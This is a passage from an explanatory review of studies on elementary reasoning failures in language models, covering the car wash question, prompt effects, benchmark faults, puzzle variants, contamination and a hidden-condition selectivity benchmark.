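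The four GPT models gave Horrocks the same wrong answer, word for word, when thinking was off. He infers that they share a single response path. If so, the four wrong answers amount to a single failure.

Thinking did not always help. GPT-5.4 failed with thinking on in Horrocks's test and again at its highest effort setting in *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report*. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6 also failed in their thinking modes, while a much smaller Qwen model with 27 billion parameters passed both with and without thinking. Of the 51 runs that Horrocks scored in May, 21 were wrong. Both tests predate GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so neither covers those models.

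Horrocks also reports an improvement in DeepSeek R1. In April, it reached the right answer in its reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to "walk". In May, it again treated the question as a riddle but kept the right answer. Horrocks credits an update by DeepSeek, but he ran this configuration only once on each date. Even without an update, a model that is right half the time would go from wrong to right in a quarter of such comparisons.

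### Changing the instructions around the question

Jo tested how much the surrounding text matters by keeping the question the same and changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a user's message. In the first study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 20 times under each of six conditions, with the distance set at 100 metres:

| System prompt | Correct out of 20 |
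|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Role, plus a reasoning framework | 17 |
| Role, framework and facts | 19 |
| Role, framework, facts and further background | 20 |

The framework, called STAR, requires the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result before it gives a recommendation. The task description seems to matter most, because once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, "drive" is the natural continuation. With the framework alone, the model described the task as getting the car there in all 17 correct answers and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

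The rise from 0 to 17 is far too large to be chance, but with only 20 runs per condition, the differences between 17, 19 and 20 could easily be. Jo nevertheless credits the background information with the last five percentage points, which come from a single run. The scoring program also had to be fixed because its first version searched for the words "walk" and "drive", treated every reply that discussed both as ambiguous, and so gave every condition 0%.

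Jo (2026) then tested the framework on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking off, in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*. With the framework in a ten-line prompt, the model gave 20 correct answers out of 20, and later 100 out of 100. With the same framework inside the prompt of more than 60 lines that Jo's interview-coaching product uses, the model gave 0 correct answers out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

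The long prompt told the model to "lead with specifics", which Jo thinks made it commit to an answer before it had reasoned. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk" and then gave a full analysis that correctly said the car was needed. This explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate in an interview, and Jo did not test the two instructions separately. The study also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the framework, so it doesn't show how much of the perfect score came from the framework rather than the newer model.

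These studies are good evidence that a model can fail a question it is able to answer. The order of the reasoning and answer fields may also have affected Opper's results, because a model that fills in its answer first can't use the reasoning it writes afterward to choose that answer. Wunderlich doesn't give the order.

The results give weaker support to the claim that the user's wording caused the failures. The question never changed, and most people wouldn't think to request a four-step analysis when asking how to get to a car wash. A prompt that makes the model state the task also supplies part of the reasoning that reasoning-focused training is meant to make automatic.

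### Faulty questions in standard tests

Established benchmarks also contain bad questions, and a model may lose a point for giving the sensible answer. Vendrow and colleagues found one in SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. In it, someone has 14 bags of cookies, with 28 cookies and 86 candies in total, and the question asks for the number of bags. The answer key gave 2 instead of 14. A problem in GSM8K begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty.

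To find such faults, the team gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one got wrong. In samples of 300 questions each, they discarded 27 from SVAMP and 26 from GSM8K, and corrected the answer key for three more in SVAMP and one more in GSM8K. The true number of faults may be higher, because this method misses any faulty question on which every model's answer matches the key.

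The effect on apparent errors varied greatly between benchmarks. The average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP and from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K, but only from 16.6 to 15.0 on the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Most of the models missed a Winograd question which says that stirring coffee with a pen is a bad idea "because it got full of ink" and asks whether "it" is the pen or the coffee.

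In Vendrow and colleagues' detailed results, at least one model made no errors on ten of the fifteen cleaned tests, although they write that on most of the tests no model scored 100%. OpenAI's o1, at high reasoning effort, had a perfect score on each of those ten. The best models missed one of 274 questions on GSM8K and three of 195 on Winograd. Nearly every other model made mistakes on most of the tests, apart from the simplest arithmetic. All these models date from January 2025 or earlier.

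Some of the remaining errors followed patterns that a faulty answer key can't explain. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that 4,422 students on six-seat buses need exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. When the team generated similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, the model made this mistake 20% of the time. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first in more than 85% of cases.

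Newer homemade tests have similar problems. The six runs in *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* produced eight misses out of 564 answers. Four came from a question that asks how many people there are after a magician pretends to saw a person in half. The expected answer is one, but the models counted the magician as well, which is at least as sensible. Two more came from a request to "say" the word "banana" without the letter b, where both Claude models objected that spoken words have no letters. The remaining two were clear mistakes. GPT-5.4 advised walking to the car wash, and GPT-5.5, at medium effort, advised waiting for a runaway pet rock to come home.

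### What a single example can establish

An anecdote can show that an error occurred even when nobody can repeat the test. Eden (2025), in *LLMs are still surprisingly bad at some simple tasks*, asked three chatbots which internet domain endings are also names of HTML elements, the building blocks of web pages. ChatGPT included .code, which is not a domain ending, and Claude found seven matches but missed about a dozen. Anyone can confirm these mistakes by comparing the two lists. But Eden names the products without the model versions or settings, so nobody can repeat the test to see whether the problem is fixed.

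A single example also can't show how common an error is, because people share surprising failures and rarely share correct answers. If a million people ask a model a question that it gets wrong once in 1,000 tries, about 1,000 of them will have a wrong answer to post. The few screenshots that go viral would look much the same if the model failed half the time.

Researchers sometimes choose test questions because models fail them. Wu and colleagues built their set of impossible requests by giving candidate questions to a strong reasoning model and keeping those it failed. When the model avoided the trap in a naturally worded question, they had another model rewrite the question to make the trap less obvious. They state that the set is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use.

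It is also hard to tell from one example whether a fix is general, because published answers to a famous question can enter training data or search results. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says of the car wash example that "it's been learned", although some models still failed it in May 2026. In a later Opper poll, one model cited published results of the car wash test to support its choice of "drive".

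Claude Opus 4.7 passed the car wash question in Horrocks's test but avoided only 54.8% of the traps that Wu and colleagues had built. A correct answer to the famous question is therefore a poor predictor of success on less familiar ones. Because of how Wu and colleagues selected the traps, the figure does not mean the model fails nearly half of ordinary questions.

### Why default settings still matter

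Even if every viral failure came from a quick or outdated model, the people using those models would still get wrong answers. The Decoder reports Karpathy's view that people who know only the free chatbots and people who use the latest paid models are talking past each other. Both groups can be right about the products they use.

Users often have to pay for longer thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced a new default model for ChatGPT's Free and Go users. Plus and Pro subscribers received an updated GPT-5.6 Sol with a slider for how much effort it spends on a reply. A test at maximum effort therefore doesn't show what a free user will get.

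The user may also have no reason to doubt the first reply. In the methodology page *The Carwash Test*, Horrocks argues for scoring only that reply because voice assistants and automated systems often act on it without a second exchange. Jo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no system prompt, corrected itself in 95% of cases when asked "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" But that question reveals the problem, and only someone who had already noticed the mistake would ask it.

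A failure with thinking off shows that reasoning-focused training has not made the model's quick answers dependable, but not that the model would fail if it had time to reason. A failure at high effort is stronger evidence that such training doesn't remove elementary failures, and GPT-5.4 has failed the car wash question at high effort in two separate tests.

Developers are trying to spare users the choice of setting by letting the system decide how long to think. In Horrocks's test, this worked for three Claude models but not for Grok 4.3 or Qwen3.6-Plus. Grok's automatic mode answered "walk" after two seconds of thinking, while its fast mode took four seconds and its expert mode 23, and both answered "drive". Each result comes from a single run, but automatic thinking has an obvious difficulty with elementary questions, because the system has to detect that a question needs thought even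 when, like the car wash question, it appears to need none.

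## Do the fixes survive a change of wording?

Leading models now correctly answer many of the questions they once got wrong. Changing the names, numbers or wording of those questions should make a difference only if a model has learned the published question rather than how to solve that kind of problem. Test questions, or close copies of them, can end up in training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it means that a score partly measures memory.

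The kind of change also affects which failures a test can expose. *MATH-Perturb* (2025), a set of altered maths problems, separates simple edits that leave the original method working from equally small edits that make it useless. New numbers can expose a model that has memorised an answer, but researchers have to change which method is right to expose one that applies a familiar method to anything resembling the original problem.

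### How many sisters Alice's brother has

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, built a test from one family puzzle. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because his sisters include Alice. The usual mistake is to answer M. Four versions pose the same problem:

| Version | Alice has | Her brother's sisters |
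|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

The team gave GPT-4 each version 60 times. It was almost never right on version 3 and almost always right on version 4, whether the team asked only for a number, asked for a solution, or told it to think carefully and double-check. Its average of 48% is therefore a poor summary of its behaviour. Most other models from that period averaged below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer.

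Asking GPT-4o repeatedly and taking its most common answer would not have helped on version 3, because that answer was 4, which is wrong.

Nezhurina and colleagues propose a score, R, that lowers a model's average when its successes are concentrated in a few versions. If pᵢ is the success rate on version i and there are K versions, then:

xᵢ = pᵢ / Σpⱼ

H = −(1 / log K) Σ xᵢ log xᵢ

R = H × (average of the pᵢ)

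H is 1 when a model does equally well on every version and 0 when all its successes come from one version. A model that is right half the time on each of four versions has an R of 0.5. A model that is always right on two versions and always wrong on the other two has the same average, but its R is 0.25.

#### Possible explanations for the swings

A model might fail because it can't handle family relations or the arithmetic. To check this, the team kept the same kind of opening sentence and changed the question:

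| Control question | Answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Knowing that sisters share their brothers |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Addition |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |

Most models did well on all three control questions, including Command R+, which had scored zero on the original problem. For a family with four sisters and one brother, the question about girls has the same answer as the question about the brother's sisters. The control questions don't require a model to look at the family from the brother's side, so models may still be failing at that step. But all four versions of the problem require it, so it doesn't explain why GPT-4 passed one and failed another.

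The versions differ in word order as well as numbers, since two mention the brothers first and two the sisters. The order probably isn't the cause either, because in a variant that added "Alice is female", GPT-4o did well on versions 2 and 4, which use different orders, and much worse on 1 and 3. In both versions it did well on, Alice has fewer sisters than brothers and the answer is small. A shortcut based on either pattern could produce the difference in performance, but four versions are too few to tell whether GPT-4o used one.

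The puzzle's intended answer also depends on the unstated assumption that the siblings share both parents. The team removed this ambiguity by replacing siblings with male and female friends and stating that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends, but the swings remained.

Success rose with model size, from near zero in the smallest models, in both the Llama 3.1 family (8 to 405 billion parameters) and the Qwen 2.5 family (1.5 to 72 billion). But the larger models still did well on some versions of the problem and badly on others. Specialised mathematical training did not guarantee success either. NuminaMath-7B, which had won a contest in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 olympiad-level problems, almost always answered the question about Alice's brother incorrectly.

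### Reasoning models on the same puzzle

By the time the team tested reasoning models, the original puzzle had been public for months. The journal version of the study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), therefore relies on less exposed variants, including the one about friends, now with six versions. It compares the results with scores on MATH-500, the set of competition problems:

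| Model | MATH-500 | Puzzle about friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 70 billion | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8 billion | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The better reasoning models outperformed ordinary ones. On average across the puzzle about friends and two harder puzzles, the largest ordinary models scored well below 20%, while most of the reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%. R1 also did much better than DeepSeek V3, which has the same base model, so R1's reasoning training probably explains much of the difference.

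Reinforcement learning doesn't seem essential for this gain. The s1.1 model learned by imitating about 1,000 examples of written reasoning, without reinforcement learning, and did better than R1. Another model improved substantially even though nobody checked whether the reasoning it imitated was correct. At least on this puzzle, learning to write out the steps may matter more than being rewarded for the right answer.

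But accuracy still varied between versions of the same puzzle. R1 was right nearly every time on version 4 of the puzzle about friends and only 20% of the time on version 1.

o1-preview came closest to solving the problem. Nezhurina and colleagues found that it was right almost every time on the original, on a variant about a sister and brother called Alice and Bob, and on a longer puzzle about cousins. It was less consistent on a puzzle about two groups of colleagues. Alice has three male and M female colleagues, and Bob's separate group contains two women. One of them, Matilda, also belongs to Alice's group. Matilda's female colleagues are Alice, the other M − 1 women in Alice's group and the other woman in Bob's, which again makes M + 1.

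Only M changes between the versions of this puzzle, yet o1-preview's success rate ranged from below 60% to above 80%, and o3-mini's from below 10% to above 90%. The journal version describes o3-mini's swings as weak, which is hard to reconcile with that range. The puzzle is only borderline elementary, since most people would need to think for a while about the part about Matilda.

The journal article appeared in January 2026 but tests models from early 2025 and before. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their variations lack diversity. The study shows that reasoning models of that generation could still fail when a problem's numbers changed, but it provides little evidence of how many other easy problems would expose the same weakness.

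### New numbers in school maths problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the same idea to a wider range of problems. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, into templates, then filled each one with 50 combinations of names and numbers. This gave them 50 new versions of the same 100-question test. In a separate test, they added a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. These are the results for some of their 25 models:

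| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions made little difference to the strongest models' scores. Scores varied less when only the names changed than when the numbers did. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on the typical new version, which Mirzadeh and colleagues take as a possible sign of contamination.

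Harder arithmetic accounts for some of the decline. The new versions had more three-digit answers, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 got 98.3% of calculations right, down from 98.9%. In a problem with four calculations, that drop would lower the chance of making no arithmetic errors from about 95.7% to about 93.4%, which could explain roughly 2 of the 8 points that the model lost.

#### The statistical objection

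In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, Ivanova and colleagues object that Mirzadeh's team, in analysing the GSM-Symbolic results, treated each model's score on the original questions as exact, although it came from only 100 questions. For a model that scores 87%, the margin of error is about 6.6 points either way, almost as large as the biggest declines among the stronger models. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh's team accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions.

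Twenty-one models did better on the original questions, but that doesn't prove they had seen those questions before. If each model had been equally likely to do better or worse, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in 1,000 studies. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those were slightly easier than the new ones, nearly every model would do better on them, even without having seen any before.

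The two sides also disagree about how much a score should vary between the 50 versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that it should hardly change, because someone who understands a grade-school problem should solve it whatever the names. The critics would expect some variation by chance. If a model had the same independent chance of success on every question, an average of 79.1% would come with a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had that average and a standard deviation of 3.0, so its scores varied no more than chance would produce. But the variation also means that the model solved some problems with one set of names and numbers and failed them with another.

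### Irrelevant details and ambiguous questions

The added details had a much larger effect. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and a small Llama model subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such details lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points and o1-preview's by about 15. Reasoning-focused training may have helped, but it didn't solve the problem.

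Some of these questions are less clear than the one about kiwis. People normally mention things because they matter, so a reader may assume that a stated detail affects the answer. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but the word "if" suggests that it counts. Ambiguous wording doesn't explain other errors. In one question, Liam buys supplies for $291 at today's prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90, although the question asked what he should pay now.

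*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, repeated the test in March with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original questions with irrelevant details had never been released, so the post used new details that Opus wrote for 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. The models' accuracy fell about as much as in the 2024 study. GPT-5.5 then checked the new details and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. On those 117 questions, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

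The result covers GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as well as the newer models. If GPT-4o loses about 32 points on one set of details and almost nothing on another, the difference must come from the details, not from progress since 2024. The post concludes that models were making a reasonable guess about what the questioner meant.

That conclusion depends on the filter, which was very strict. It rejected a detail about an item having cost €12 the month before, and another about bags having held a different weight the previous season. Most people would ignore both, much as they would ignore last year's prices in the question about Liam. A language model may also be more likely to call a detail ambiguous if it is the kind that misleads language models, and the filter would then remove the questions that cause errors. A second model applying the same standard approved 36% of the details instead of 12%,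 though the drop was negligible on those too. With only 117 questions, a real drop of 3 or 4 points could also go unnoticed.

The retest makes the 2024 result much weaker evidence that models can't reason, because ambiguity probably caused a large part of the drop. But the retest doesn't show that models can always tell which details matter.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

Adding a detail makes a question slightly harder, if anything. Malek and colleagues instead made the answers to 97 well-known puzzles obvious, changing as little of the text as possible. The new versions should be easier for a model that works from the question, but they may be harder for one that recalls the original solution.

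One of the original problems concerns 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because the three counts always leave different remainders when divided by 3. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting lowers two counts by one and raises the other by two. Lowering a count by one has the same effect on its remainder as raising it by two, so the three remainders stay different. If all 45 chameleons were one colour, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, and all the remainders would be 0.

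The trivial version changes 13 to 15. There are now 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, so each purple one can meet a different yellow one. After 15 meetings, all 47 chameleons are maroon. A solver only has to notice that two of the numbers are equal, and doesn't need remainders.

Four people marked the models' answers to both sets:

| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions | Difference in points |
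|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |

Every model did worse on the trivial versions than on the difficult ones. The difference shrank from about 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 13 for o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. But reasoning-focused training can't explain all of this reduction, because R1, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had about the same difference as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off. These three reasoning models did better on both the trivial and the difficult versions.

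Many of the errors came from reasoning carried over from the original puzzles. Malek and colleagues checked the written solutions for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. They found them in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers to the trivial versions, and 22 of those 32 solutions were nearly identical to the one for the original puzzle. The same reasoning sometimes appeared in correct answers. o1 answered "yes" to the trivial chameleon question, but only after setting up the argument about remainders and finding that it no longer ruled out a single colour. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair up.

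#### The same easy problem in new words

A model might also fail the trivial versions because it can't solve them in any form. To test this, the team rewrote 64 of them with short answers, changing the setting but keeping the logic. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third team, so the Spurs and Arsenal fans can all become Chelsea fans.

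| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions | Trivial versions in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All the models did better when the wording no longer resembled the famous puzzle. The logic hadn't changed, so this is good evidence that memory of the original caused some of the errors. GPT-4o gained 19 points and o1 gained 9. o1 still got 41% of the reworded questions wrong, so memory of the puzzle's text explains only part of its difficulty. o1 may have matched the football-fan questions to the old puzzle, or some of the "obvious" answers may be less obvious than the team intended.

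o3 no longer found the trivial versions harder than the originals. Its 5-point gain from the new wording amounts to about three questions, too few to establish that memory still affected it. Gemini 2.0 Flash shows that thinking doesn't always help. The thinking model did about as well as the ordinary one on the original puzzles but scored 17 points lower on the trivial versions.

The scores for the 64 questions can't be combined with those for all 97. o3 solved 85 original puzzles on the full set and about 47 on the subset. If both figures came from the same marked answers, o3 would have solved 38 of the remaining 33 puzzles, which is impossible, so the team must have used different answers or marked them differently. o3's lack of a gap on the subset therefore doesn't cancel the 13-point gap on the full set.

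### Learning to reason or learning the test

A gap can shrink because a remedy works or because models have become familiar with the test. The Alice puzzle shows how hard it is to tell which. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, shortly after the puzzle was first published. It solved three of the four original versions every time, which no earlier model had done, and did just as well when Bob replaced Alice. On an unpublished variant with both Alice and Bob, its success rate fell sharply and again depended on the numbers in the puzzle.

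Nezhurina and colleagues suspected contamination and tested whether it could produce this pattern. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which had almost always failed, on examples generated from the original template. It became nearly perfect on most of the original versions and did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it still did poorly on the variant with both Alice and Bob.

Contamination could therefore explain the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but outsiders cannot check this directly because Anthropic has not published the model's training data. Claude 3 Opus, which came out before the puzzle was published, also did much worse on the variant with Alice and Bob than on the original. So a model can do worse on that variant without having seen the original in training.

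The fine-tuned Llama model coped with new numbers and a new name, so it would have scored full marks on a variation test that changed only those. Once a template is public, developers or their data suppliers can generate thousands of examples from it, deliberately or not. Passing such a test then shows that a model has learned the template, which takes more than memorising one answer but doesn't require understanding family relations.

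Contamination is a less convincing explanation for the progress on trivial puzzles. The original puzzles had been online for years, but Malek and colleagues published their altered versions only after o3 was released. Training on the originals should have made o3 more likely to repeat their answers, yet it did much better than earlier models. This is some of the best evidence that newer models respond more to the wording of a question, though o3 differs from earlier models in more than its reasoning training. The argument doesn't apply to models released since then, because the altered puzzles are now public too.

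For current models, new questions are more informative than old ones. On *Humanity's First Exam*, even the best models scored noticeably lower when they had to get every related version of a question right on every run. Published answers can't easily explain this drop, since a model that had memorised them would do well on every version. However, the stricter score also requires correct answers on repeated runs, so some of the drop would have occurred without any change of wording.

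## Does a right answer show that the model noticed the hidden condition?

A model that recommends driving to the car wash may have worked out that the car has to be there, or it may just tend to recommend driving. Wunderlich found one model that chose "drive" because walking burns calories. A test in which every question has a hidden condition gives both kinds of model full marks.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026), by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, removes the hidden condition to test whether a model had noticed it. One scenario asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash five minutes away to get a car washed. In the changed version, the errand is to pick up a gift card from the car wash counter, so walking becomes the better answer. A model that took the condition into account should switch from "drive" to "walk", while a model that always favours driving will get the second question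 wrong.

### Missing a condition and over-applying it

A model can go wrong in two ways. It misses a condition when it recommends walking to get the car washed, and it over-applies one when it recommends driving to buy the gift card. The team combines both errors in a measure called selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the action that respects the condition (driving, in this example) when the condition holds, and p_R is how often it chooses the same action when the condition is removed. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that always says "drive", always says "walk" or chooses at random scores 0.

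In the strictest of the team's three tests, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the action that respects the condition every time the condition held and 18% of the time when it did not, for a selectivity of 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. GPT-5.4's selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and human raters scored 0.87. Claude would have appeared perfect on an ordinary test, but it over-applied conditions nearly twice as often as people did.

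Selectivity gives the two errors equal weight, but they are seldom equally bad for the user. Someone who walks to the car wash without the car wastes the trip, while someone who drives there for a gift card wastes a little fuel. Some bias toward the cautious answer may therefore be sensible, but it is not evidence that the model noticed the hidden condition.

### Changing the distance

The first test measured log p(walk) − log p(drive) for each prompt in seven open-weight models, as the distance grew from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The value is positive when the model gives walking a higher probability than driving. The test compared trips to a car wash with trips to a coffee shop, where nobody needs to bring a car.

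The two curves had much the same shape, but the car wash curve was lower. A model that treated the condition as a rule would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. Walking was less likely for the car wash than for coffee, but still about 130 times as likely as driving.

| Model | Average car wash score at 100 metres | Car wash: first distance favouring driving | Coffee shop: first distance favouring driving |
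|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | +13.8 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | +4.7 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | +12.0 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | +5.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | +2.2 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | +2.3 | 3 km | Never |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | −2.4 | 10 m | 500 m |

Across the four Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, the preference for walking dropped, rose and dropped again. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, the larger model did much better than the smaller one, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

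The team measured these probabilities before the models generated any text, so the results show the models' immediate preferences, not the answers they would give after reasoning. The method can also produce odd results, such as GPT-OSS-20B's preference for walking 100 kilometres to get coffee.

Some hidden conditions influence the models' answers more strongly. In another series, the tempting option was a cheaper business that could not provide the service. Five of six models rejected it at every price tested, from $0 to $500. When the errand was to bring home a large purchase, four of the six chose the workable option at every distance tested.

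### Conditions that models miss most often

The second test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, covers a wider range of everyday decisions. It has 500 prompts, including 142 scenarios with a hidden condition and 141 rewrites without it. The team asked 14 models each prompt ten times and let them answer freely. In the scenarios with a condition, accuracy depended on its kind:

| What the hidden condition concerns | Example | Average accuracy |
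|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object has to be there | A car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability: the means must be able to do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: a precondition has to hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| Scope: the business has to offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Procedure: a step or time window has to be met | Visiting a shop that is closed | 81.7% |

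The car wash question thus belongs to the kind that models answer least accurately. On questions with presence conditions, accuracy ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tang found a similar weakness in *BrainBench*, where the eight models averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint. Those questions have no condition-free versions, so the score measures how often models missed a condition but not how often they applied one that wasn't there.

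The team also varied how tempting the wrong answer was in 19 scenarios. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue, such as "literally 50 meters from my front door", to 84.3% with a weak one. The weak version of the car wash question puts the car wash two miles away, where many people would drive for any errand. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the right answer depending less on the hidden condition, rather than from models noticing it more.

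Average accuracy fell from 84.2% to 73.9% when the condition was removed. But the rewrites often changed other things. The rewritten gift card scenario, for example, drops a road trip and adds a friend's birthday. The two versions of a scenario also differ in length by about ten words on average. A model might change its answer, or fail to, because of one of these differences.

### One hundred matched pairs

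The third test, CORE-100, removes most of these differences. The two versions in each of its 100 pairs differ by a single fact and by at most two words in length. Five raters answered each version, and the team kept a pair only if at least four chose the expected action for each version. No rater saw both versions of a scenario in the same round. Two auditors then had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

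The team discarded 41 of the 141 candidates, most for failing validation. One was the car wash scenario with the road trip, which failed even after a rewrite. The viral version would also fall short of four in five, since only 71.5% of people in Opper's survey chose "drive".

Ten models answered each version seven times, choosing between two options:

| | Condition-respecting when the condition holds | Same action when it does not | Selectivity |
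|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 |
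| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.41 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than people, and the tenth, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was more selective by a margin too small to mean much. All ten were more accurate when the condition held than when it did not, so ordinary accuracy made them all look better than they were. Among the models, Claude Opus 4.6 falls from first by ordinary accuracy to fourth by selectivity, while DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second.

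Presence conditions were again the ones that models missed. GPT-5.4 answered correctly 47% of the time on the 16 presence scenarios and every time on the other 84. When a prompt asked whether to walk or drive across the street to get new tyres fitted to a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. However, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every presence question correctly. Over-application rates varied less between kinds of condition, from 19 to 28%.

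Repeating the question would seldom have helped, because the models' remaining errors were consistent rather than occasional. Claude Opus 4.6 gave at least five right answers out of seven on 95% of all the prompts, and on those same prompts it gave seven out of seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern on 89.8% of the prompts.

#### How far to trust the human baseline

The human score of 0.87 is probably too high, because it comes from the same ratings used to select the pairs. A pair was kept only if at least 80% of raters chose the condition-respecting action when the condition held and at most 20% chose it when the condition did not hold, so human selectivity could not have fallen below 0.6. A fairer comparison would need new raters for the final 100 pairs.

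The raters were also 22 trained volunteers who saw revised versions of some scenarios in later rounds. These limitations make it uncertain how many of the nine models would still score below a new group of people. They don't affect the comparison between models or the finding that models over-apply conditions.

### Prompts that seem to help

When models were told to list whatever has to be true before answering, GPT-5.4 answered 74.8% of the 500 prompts correctly all ten times, up from 65.8% without the instruction. Llama 4 Scout improved from 51.2% to 57.8%. Both gains look like progress on hidden conditions.

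Llama's overall gain came from condition-free rewrites, where its score rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. Its score on scenarios with a condition fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question.

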